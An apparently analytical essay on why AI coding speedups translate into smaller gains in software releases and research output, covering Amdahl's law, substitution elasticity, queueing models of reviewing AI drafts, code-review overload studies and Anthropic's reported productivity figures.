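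Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, applied the idea to whole economies. He argued that when inputs are complements, problems anywhere along a production chain can cut output sharply. Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) use the idea to study automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Their main assumption is σ = 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. Those estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in the model they are upper limits on σ.

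They also cite the history of computers. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes much cheaper should take a smaller share of total spending, just as faster coding takes up less of the researcher's week. The share of US business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose to about 4.3% around 2000 but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously and businesses have found many new uses for it. This is good evidence that computers and the rest of the economy are complements, but σ for coding and research judgment inside an AI laboratory could be higher or lower.

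Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person with a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Jones thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

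Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, gives some of the article's numbers. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so by Amdahl's law free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In another of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The ceiling with effort fixed is also 19% when s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. With the same values, the ceiling would be about 138% if everyone whom AI displaced could do the remaining work equally well, so the gain even for a whole economy depends heavily on whether people can move to other work.

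### Whether organizations can escape by making something else

Critics of Amdahl's law have long objected that people with faster tools don't keep doing the same work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) described three physics and engineering programs run on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Only 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence, but by Amdahl's law even that should have limited the speedup to about 110 to 200. Gustafson's team reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

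Researchers got these speedups by making the problems larger. Scientists with a more powerful computer usually choose a finer grid or more time steps, and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, hardly grows. Gustafson therefore based the speedup on how long a single processor would have taken to do the larger job. If the parallel part takes a share p of the running time on the more powerful computer, the speedup is (1−p) + p·g, which grows without limit as g increases.

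Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 5.5 for the researcher who still codes for half the week at ten times the speed. Like other speedups calculated on a new mix of work, this overstates the gain in value, which is a factor of 3.2 if σ is 1. Gustafson was right that Amdahl's law doesn't limit how much work people can do, but whether the value of that work has a limit still depends on σ.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is some evidence that AI researchers do change the mix of coding and other work. If they spent half their time coding before, they could at most double their code at σ = 0, because code and other work would have to grow together. Kwa also thinks very low values above zero are implausible. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to code more than a hundred times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding to produce eight times the code. Kwa argues that σ is probably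 at least 0.5.

That argument holds only if the new lines of code are about as useful as the old ones and staff divide their time to advance the research most. Kwa doubts both, since AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may code more because it has become fun or convenient. If much of the extra code has little value, the eightfold rise is weaker evidence about σ, and U is lower than the formula gives.

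Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding another essential task can reduce output, because one more thing has to go well. They treat most innovation as a better way of doing an old task, as when farmers replaced hand tools with an ox and plow and later with a GPS-guided tractor. In an AI laboratory, automated tests that replace some line-by-line review would be this kind of innovation. They would speed up the slow part of the work, which would help even if σ stayed the same.

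The objection succeeds against the strict form of Amdahl's law, but an organization that can change what it makes may still face a ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends on how σ behaves after speedups far larger than anyone has observed. The CES formula assumes that σ stays constant, which is convenient but may be wrong. A laboratory might easily replace some judgment with extra experiments at first, then find the rest much harder to replace.

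The formulas also assume that nobody speeds up the slow part. Amdahl acknowledged in 1967 that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Forecasters disagree about this assumption as much as about σ. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. Its prediction is higher because its author expects automation earlier.

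## Review and rework: how faster drafts can slow the whole workflow

In Amdahl's law and the CES formula, speeding up one kind of work at worst leaves total output unchanged. Neither formula includes mistakes that someone must fix later, or the time work spends waiting for review. When both matter, a tool that reduces a team's average effort per task can still make each task take longer to finish.

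*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show how this can happen. Tasks such as code changes, insurance claims or legal files reach a team at random times, at an average rate of λ an hour. People can do each task by hand, or AI can produce a draft using almost no human time, and a person then spends time checking it. If the check misses an error, the task comes back and the same team has to repair it.

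### One reviewer and a queue

For a team that works like a single reviewer, the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it is

W = ρ/(1−ρ) × (1+c²)/2 × m

Here m is the average human time per task, including any repair, and ρ = λm is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The variability of tasks, c², is the variance of the human time per task divided by m².

The first factor depends on how busy the reviewer is. It equals 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. It rises this steeply because a busy reviewer has little idle time to catch up after several tasks arrive together. The second factor is ½ when every task takes the same time, and grows as task lengths become more uneven. The third is the average length of a task.

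Suppose 0.5 tasks arrive each hour. By hand, every task takes exactly one hour. With AI, review takes 0.3 hours, and 10% of tasks return for 5 more hours of repair, so the average effort falls to 0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.8 hours. The table compares the two at this arrival rate and at 0.95 tasks an hour.

| | 0.5 an hour, by hand | 0.5 an hour, with AI | 0.95 an hour, by hand | 0.95 an hour, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
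| Reviewer busy (ρ) | 50% | 40% | 95% | 76% |
| Load factor | 1 | 0.67 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Variability factor | 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.5 | 2.26 |
| Average hours per task (m) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average wait in hours (W) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

At the lower rate, AI saves a fifth of the effort but more than doubles the wait. A task that arrives while the reviewer is busy must wait for the current job to finish. When the work is done by hand, that job has half an hour left on average. With AI, most jobs are very short, but the few that need repair take up about two-thirds of the reviewer's working time. A new task is therefore quite likely to arrive during one of them, which raises the average time left on the current job to 1.8 hours. The reviewer is busy a little less often than before, but not enough to make up for the longer delays.

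At the higher rate, the reviewer working by hand is idle only 5% of the time, so a delay to one task delays many others. AI raises the idle time to 24%. Because the reviewer was almost overloaded, this extra time shortens the wait by more than the occasional long repair lengthens it. The two methods give equal waits at about 0.9 tasks an hour.

Bartolucci and Vivo express the trade-off as an inequality. Writing H for work by hand and A for work with AI, they find that AI shortens the wait only if

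(1+c²_A)/(1+c²_H) < (m_H/m_A)² × (1−λm_A)/(1−λm_H)

The left side is the added variability, and the right side is how much variability the time saved can offset. In the example, the left side is about 4.5. The right side is 1.9 at 0.5 tasks an hour, which is too little to offset the added variability, and 7.5 at 0.95 tasks an hour, which is more than enough.

Better drafts shorten the wait more than faster reviews do. At 0.5 tasks an hour, halving the time spent on each review, with no change in errors, would cut the wait from 1.2 hours to 1.0. Halving the share of tasks that need repair would cut it to about 0.5 hours, the same as when the work is done by hand.

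### What overloaded reviewers do

So far the reviewer has spent the same 0.3 hours on every draft, but an experienced reviewer can often tell which drafts look risky. Let π be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a draft contains an error. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that r hours of checking lower this chance to π·e^(−κr), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. Let K be the loss from an escaped error, and θ the value of an hour of the reviewer's time, since other tasks are waiting. The reviewer chooses r to minimize the total loss, θr + Kπe^(−κr).

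The reviewer does best to pass any draft whose risk π is below θ/(κK) without checking it, and to spend (1/κ)·ln(κKπ/θ) hours on each of the others. With κ = 2, K = 10 and θ = 1, the reviewer skips drafts with a risk below 5% and spends about an hour on one with a risk of 40%. If the queue grows until θ is 4, the reviewer skips drafts with a risk below 20% and spends only about 21 minutes on the 40% draft.

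Even a careful reviewer can therefore reasonably respond to a long queue by checking less, but this can happen just when more drafts are risky. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's simulations, risky drafts become more common, which adds to the reviewer's work, and the reviewer goes from skipping drafts with a risk below 11% to skipping those with a risk below 33%.

This result depends on K staying the same as the queue grows. If the same overloaded team has to repair the errors, its repair time also becomes more valuable as the queue grows, so skipping a check looks less attractive. If repair time were the only consequence of an error, the threshold wouldn't move. The argument is stronger when most of the burden falls on customers or another department.

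The model also covers a team with more work than it can do. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and a reviewer needs an hour to do each by hand, the backlog keeps growing. A task done with AI takes the reviewer 0.8 hours on average, so the backlog stops growing once about 45% of tasks go through AI. This works only because review plus expected repair takes less time than doing the task by hand. If repairs took 8 hours instead of 5, an AI task would take 1.1 hours on average, and using AI would add to the backlog no matter how fast the drafts came.

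Even in the favorable case, the most the reviewer can handle rises only from 1 task an hour to 1.25 once repairs are included. Checking a draft takes less than a third as long as doing the task by hand, so a company that measured only review time would conclude that its reviewer could handle more than three times as much work. It would also overestimate the gain if it didn't measure the time other people spent dealing with errors that got past review.

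The numbers above are only an illustration, and Bartolucci and Vivo have not tested their theory on field data. They also treat the whole team as one server. With several reviewers, a long repair would tie up only one of them, and a reviewer might put the repair aside to clear some short reviews first. Both would reduce the effect. The formula also counts a review and its repair as one continuous job. If repairs came back later as separate jobs, the 1.2-hour wait would be closer to 1.1 hours. But waits would be longer if work arrived in bursts, as it does before a deadline.

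Bartolucci and Vivo also assume that all tasks are alike, so in their model a team that isn't overloaded always gets the shortest wait by using AI for everything or for nothing. Real teams can keep the difficult tasks for people. The model keeps the error rate fixed, although AI systems have been improving quickly. The mathematics also isn't specific to AI, since outsourcing work to a cheap but careless contractor would have the same effect.

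### Review load and defects in real companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the best independent record of how AI use affects reviewers' workload. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

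Reviewers responded much as the model predicts. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. These figures can't show whether people skipped the safest changes, as a reviewer in the model would, or just the ones they had no time for.

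After adjusting for size, pull requests labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. The label wasn't assigned at random, so some of the delay may reflect harder tasks. But by the end of the period the company had begun approving some changes automatically, which probably hid part of the delay.

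*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found similar pressure at a large multinational software company, based on interviews with 24 developers and 2,590 survey responses. Among respondents who could compare with the time before AI-written code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. In the same group, 47% said their reviews had become less thorough and 19% said more thorough. One developer said that colleagues in a hurry want an approval rather than a review.

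The interviews also cast some doubt on whether reviewers can pick out the risky drafts. Developers used to decide how closely to read a change partly from what they knew of its author. One told Newman and colleagues that this no longer worked, and that every change now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. Respondents also said they more often encountered authors who couldn't explain their own changes, and code that was subtly wrong. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team realized only after accepting it. On another team, several changes that depended on one another were open at once, so nobody could tell what merging one of them would do. These are recollections, and the survey's response rate was about 9%, so the direction of the reported changes is more reliable than the percentages.

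The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code contains more defects. At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to the study, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against gradual damage, because these measures miss unnoticed bugs and code that works but is hard to maintain.

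Open-source data give some further reassurance. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, identified the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code made these changes only a third as often as its share of all changes would predict, and two other agents were also below their share. This doesn't prove that agents write safer code, because they may work on files that people seldom need to fix, and the measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people in the same projects, and followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people, so results may depend on which tool a team uses.

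*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites estimates by He and colleagues that AI coding tools increased code warnings by 30% and code complexity by 41%. In *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), Google's DORA research program associates AI with both faster software delivery and greater instability, which broadly means that more releases fail or need urgent repair.

Companies that sell tools for measuring engineering teams report much larger problems. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives increases for 2026 of 441% in median review time and 243% in incidents per pull request. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* describes code becoming easier to maintain even as engineers became less confident in changes. Both firms profit from concern about these problems, and neither set of figures comes from a controlled comparison.

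A team's repair work can grow even if AI-written code is no worse than human code. If the number of changes triples and the same share of them fail, the team has three times as many failures to fix. Fixing them uses up some of the team's gain from faster coding, in addition to any later losses between finished code and released software.

### Automated review at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic has responded to its own review bottleneck by giving much of the reviewing to Claude. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 product announcement, several AI agents work in parallel to search each new pull request for bugs. The system then checks each suspected bug to remove false alarms, ranks the rest by severity and posts them for the author and reviewer. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs customers $15 to $25 on average. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests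 that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong.

Those figures come from a seller, and more comments don't necessarily mean fewer failures. Anthropic's retrospective test is more informative. Automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs, and these had caused real incidents after getting past engineers whom Anthropic considers among the best in the world at building such systems. The review would have prevented those incidents only if engineers had acted on its warnings. A similar reduction in escaped errors would cut the wait in the earlier example from 1.2 hours to about 0.7, which is still longer than the wait by hand.

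*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team that builds Claude Code required a person to approve every change in March but no longer did by October. Claude tests each change, and a second agent reads it before the author opens a pull request. More agents then look for bugs and security flaws, and a classifier estimates the risk and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

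Between June and September the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%, so the total number it undid probably changed little. This is good evidence that a team can reduce human review without an obvious rise in failures, but it comes from the team itself, and better models may have contributed as much as the new review process.

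The team counts the time people spend fixing bad code as review time, so skipping a check doesn't count as saving time if it leads to a long repair. It also shortens repairs by releasing changes gradually and keeping ways to switch them off or reverse them. In the queueing model, shorter repairs greatly reduce waiting. If repairs in the earlier example took one hour instead of five, the average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be less than five minutes.

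Automated review has its own costs and blind spots. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In Anthropic's main shared codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Fully reviewing every change at the March price would cost at least $450,000 a day, although Anthropic presumably pays less than its customers and small changes need less work.

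Claude may also miss the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer reports having a model from a different company or of a different version check 51 changes that Claude had already passed.

The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. This is a small sample from one person's logs, and the developer may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. Still, it suggests that more rounds of review by the same model won't catch everything.

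Outside Anthropic, automated review has not clearly relieved reviewers. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up, and if anything slightly harder. This may be because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI. Demand for such tools is still growing. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents in November, and calls the pull request queue the new constraint on software teams.

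Review also teaches people how the code works, and they don't learn that from an automated reviewer's approval. In the survey, 62% said reviewing now felt less like a chance to mentor colleagues, though respondents were divided on whether it had become less useful for understanding the code. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase. That may cause few problems while Claude can find and repair most faults, but a fault it can't repair will take longer to fix if no engineer knows that part of the code.

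## From code written to software shipped and used

Studies of code review usually stop at the merge, but users gain nothing from a change until the team releases it. Demirer and colleagues followed developers' work through to release, then checked whether app stores had more software and whether people used it.

### How the study compared developers

The study combines the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that return a finished pull request. Subscription records or traces in public code show when each developer started using a tool. For Claude Code, the trace is a CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions for the agent.

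Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who never visibly adopted any of the tools, and used that developer's activity from exactly a year earlier. The two developers were both active around the matching date and had made similar numbers of commits in the eleven weeks before it. They chose the earlier year because a developer with no visible AI use in 2025 might well have been using AI in private. They measured each person's weekly output as a multiple of their own earlier average. The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting had passed.

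People may adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins, which would make almost any tool look effective. Before adoption, though, output moved in parallel for adopters and their matches. The study also ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect on commits. Adoption of Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, was followed by a lasting increase of 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect jumped after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, which is hard to explain by a busy period that began months earlier.

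### From seventeen times the code to 1.3 times the releases

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
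| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column adds three separate estimates. Nobody followed one group of developers through all three generations, and the autocomplete figures come from 2022. If people who adopted agents already had the benefit of autocomplete, multiplying the effects would be more accurate than adding them. Commits would then rise 3.3-fold, but releases still only about 1.3-fold.

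The combined figure for commits includes autonomous agents, but the one for releases doesn't, because these agents can't publish releases themselves and the data don't show how much they contributed to those that people published. Leaving them out of both figures gives 2.5 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, so the gap remains wide. The 20% estimate for interactive agents may also include some of the effect of autonomous agents, since many of the developers it covers used both kinds.

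The results vary a lot by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but hardly changed among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex, even though their own code grew by 793%. The two groups may have differed before they chose a tool, so this isn't a fair comparison of the products.

### Why most of the gain disappears early

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. AI can make that effort more productive, as autocomplete does for someone typing code, or produce output itself. In the model, AI output counts only if someone reviews it. If developers spend h hours on review and can check φ units an hour, at most φh units are usable, however many the agent produces. Full automation corresponds to an infinite φ.

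If human effort stays fixed and σ is 0.25, the CES formula gives the gain at each stage as

(w/G³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

where G is the gain at the stage below and w is the weight on that stage's output. With w = 0.9, a tenfold gain becomes about 2.1 times at the next stage, then 1.7, then 1.5.

Most of the gain is lost at the first stage because input rises tenfold while human effort stays the same. Effort then becomes almost the only constraint, so even infinite input would have raised output to just 2.15 times its original level. The next stage receives 2.1 times its original input, which is much less out of proportion to the effort available there, so it passes on more of the gain. Measured in logarithms, the first stage passes on a third of the original gain, and the second passes on 72% of what remains.

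The weight of 0.9 is only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues estimated the real values from the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have carried over from earlier ones. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and a weight of 0.75. The table compares that fit with the measured effects and shows what the same values would imply for interactive agents if they too helped only with writing code.

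| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, fitted | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, if they only sped up writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

Interactive agents did much better than that at every stage, presumably because they also help people edit many files together and prepare changes for review. A tool's effect therefore depends on where in the chain it enters. With the fitted values, making code infinitely fast to write would raise releases by about 9%, while doubling the number of pull requests, by whatever means, would raise releases by 25%. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI moves into the later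 stages.

### How well the data support σ = 0.25

The estimate of σ depends heavily on the 228% rise in lines of code, because the main sign of strong complementarity is how much smaller the effect on files is. But lines of code are a poor measure of work, and agents tend to write longer code than people do. Code length is less of a problem for autocomplete, since developers accept or reject each suggestion. However, people who took up Docker also wrote 183% more lines, so much of the autocomplete figure could reflect busy periods rather than autocomplete itself.

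If the fit starts from files instead, σ = 1 with a weight of 0.65 matches the remaining figures about as well as σ = 0.25 does. The difference matters because the gain has no ceiling at σ = 1. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and its parameters suggestive. The estimate also assumes that developers had not yet shifted time toward the slow stages.

A review on the Muratbuffalo blog (2026) objects that software doesn't move along a production line, since a single commit may change fifty files. It instead applies Amdahl's law to the results, treating commits as the part of the work that AI speeds up. By this estimate, that part is 32% to 36% of the work for every generation of tools, which would limit the gain in releases to about 53%. The review finds this share plausible because developers typically spend 20% to 40% of their week writing code.

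That agreement is weaker than it looks. The figure for autonomous agents uses the combined totals, in which autonomous agents get no credit for releases, so it isn't independent of the others. The answer also depends on using commits as the unit, and we can't tell from the data whether that is the right choice. With lines of code, the share would be 13% for autocomplete and 19% for interactive agents, and the higher share would limit the gain to 24%.

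### Which developers gained, and what counts as a release

The headline figures average each person's percentage change, so they give a hobbyist as much weight as a full-time engineer. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their total output rises by only 11%.

Developers who had been less active gained far more from interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues split users of these agents into ten groups for each kind of output, according to how much of it they produced before adopting them. The tenth who had written the most code wrote 3% less after adoption, and the tenth who had released the most showed no change in releases. In the next most active tenth for each measure, code rose by 14% and releases by 10%. The groups for code and releases don't contain the same people, but the large gap between the increases in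 code and releases seems to come mainly from people who had written little code.

The study could also measure a change in releases only for the people, about 12% of the sample, who had released something before adopting the tool. They were probably busier than average. If so, part of the drop from 741% to 20% comes from comparing different people, and a bottleneck explains less of the drop.

Other problems make the release figure too high or too low:

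- Docker went with a 12% increase in releases, which is more than the effect of autocomplete and over half the effect of interactive agents. If all of that reflects busy periods, the true gain from interactive agents could be as low as 8%.
- For each project, the study records only whether there was a release in a given week. A project that releases twice in a week counts once, and a major new version counts the same as a small correction, so the measure misses any growth in what each release contains.
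- A release counts for everyone who worked on the project in the previous twelve weeks. Developers who spread themselves over more projects will therefore be linked to more releases, even if no project releases more often.
- Many teams update websites and internal tools continuously and never publish a formal release.

The public data also leave out most commercial software. Judging by GitHub's internal records, the study could identify only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent in November 2025, because the rest used it only in private projects. The identifiable users did 73% of their agent work in public projects, so the study probably describes them fairly well. It is less informative about companies, and it doesn't measure how much they would gain after reorganizing for a few years. Even the effect on releases grew gradually over the 30 weeks the study covered.

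For the average adopter, releases very likely grew much less than code did. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, and the study only weakly supports any particular ceiling.

### More apps, but no more use

If AI has greatly increased the amount of useful software, some of the increase should appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues tracked new releases in four stores up to May 2026. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to 42,000 a month in January 2025, and have since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

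Total use did not rise with the number of apps. For each month's new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, the study added up downloads over the first three months. Apple doesn't publish downloads, so the study counted user ratings there instead. The totals were flat for Apple and Google and continued an earlier decline for Chrome. Over 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

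One explanation is that many of the new apps aren't very good. AI makes it easy to produce an app that a store will accept, but the developer still has to test it, polish it and learn what users want. In that case the bottleneck is in production, as it is for releases. The other explanation is that the new apps are as good as earlier ones but users haven't found them. People have limited time to try new apps, and search rankings and recommendations can promote only so many. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

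Demirer and colleagues go further and rule out that the new apps helped people by suiting their tastes better, since a growing share found almost no users. That seems too strong. If the share of Chrome extensions that fail to reach ten users rose from 18% to 31%, the number that do reach ten still rises as long as new extensions increase by more than about a fifth, and they have increased by much more than that since 2023. People may have switched to apps they like better without using more apps in total. Three months is also a short time for a new app to become known.

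Which explanation is right matters when applying these results to AI research. A shortage of user attention would hold back a company selling phone apps, but a laboratory can use a better training method without the public noticing it. Poor testing and judgment would be a problem for both.

### What happened inside teams and companies

Evidence from companies covers much of the private work that GitHub's public data miss, though it usually comes from surveys or from firms with something to sell. In 2024, Google's annual DORA survey of software professionals linked AI use to less software delivered, less stable releases and less time on valuable work, even though respondents said AI made them more productive (RedMonk, 2025). The 2025 survey linked AI use to more software delivered, but still to less stable releases.

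DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Google Cloud (2025), teams gained when they could change one part of a system without disturbing the rest and quickly learned whether a change worked. Teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing. These are correlations between survey answers, so well-run teams may have adopted AI more effectively or already been improving.

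A higher failure rate can offset some of the gain. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites an estimate from DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. At those rates, a team that shipped 30% more changes would have 56% more failures. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report also describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output climbs. A company that measures its gain during that dip could easily conclude that AI doesn't work.

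Records of actual work conflict. Faros, which measures 22,000 developers for its customers, found in 2025 that AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests per developer but no improvement in what organizations delivered. Its 2026 figures almost reverse the pattern on GitHub. Merged pull requests were up only 16%, while completed tasks were up 34% and completed epics, the large pieces of work that tasks belong to, were up 66%. If those numbers are right, the gain was greater for larger units of work. But that may be because teams started putting more into each pull request or defining smaller epics.

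Averages can also hide very uneven gains. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarizes CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build-and-test runs it performed for software teams. Average activity grew by 59% in a year, but most of the increase came from the top 5% of teams. Fewer than one team in twenty had learned to ship code as fast as AI let them write it. For the typical team, activity on branches, where developers write code before merging it, grew by 15%.

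*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) finds that differences between GitHub projects account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve. It also finds that projects differ more in how they handle agents' work than in how they handle people's. A single value of σ for all software teams therefore misses much of this variation, since a pull request from the same agent may take days to resolve on one project and minutes on another.

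Code review isn't always the bottleneck, either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month it studied from about May 2025, and that in the typical project almost none of the agents' pull requests skipped review. Agents may get the easier changes, and reviewers may approve some changes quickly without checking them carefully. But in these projects at least, longer waits to merge agents' changes can't be the main reason releases rose only slightly.

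Some delays begin before anyone writes code. For *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer*, Steghöfer (2026) interviewed eight product owners at XITASO, a German software company with 240 employees. Product owners decide with customers what a team should build. AI saved them a lot of time on jobs such as turning a specification into a list of tasks, but they still set priorities and estimated effort themselves because the tools did neither reliably. Their teams and customers couldn't keep up with the faster work, and some customers forbade AI altogether. One product owner used Claude Code instead of asking the developers whether a request was feasible, which was faster but removed a conversation from which both sides might have learned. Steghöfer works at the company and interviewed only people who already used AI, so the results show how a bottleneck can arise rather than how common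 it is.

Surveys disagree about whether developers' time savings from AI are growing. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers saving at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. DX's *AI in engineering* reports that developers save more time every quarter, but that companies' rising spending on AI hasn't brought a comparable increase in innovation.

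Companies are trying to get more code through the later stages. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that after AI helped Spotify more than double the changes it merged each month, the company reviewed its quality controls and changed how it tests and monitors software and reverses faulty updates. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move the people this frees to merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests using AI to cut the paperwork around approvals. He expects some bottlenecks to be harder to remove, because they involve technical work that AI doesn't yet do well or knowledge that only people inside the company have.

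## How much faster researchers at AI companies have become

The output of AI companies that matters for takeoff is progress toward a better model, which is much harder to count than their software releases. Most estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers therefore start from something easier to measure, such as how much code staff produce or how productive they feel. Anthropic has published figures of 4, 8, 45 and 52, each for a different quantity.

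### What Anthropic's figures count

| Figure | Date | What grew by that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | March 2026 | Research staff's own estimate of their output, compared with having no AI |
| 52 times | April 2026 | The speed of a small training program after Claude rewrote it |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Over 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 | Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |

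The fourfold figure is the median answer in a poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, a new model, with what they would have produced without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic finds the answer plausible but thinks the true gain in March was probably somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps.

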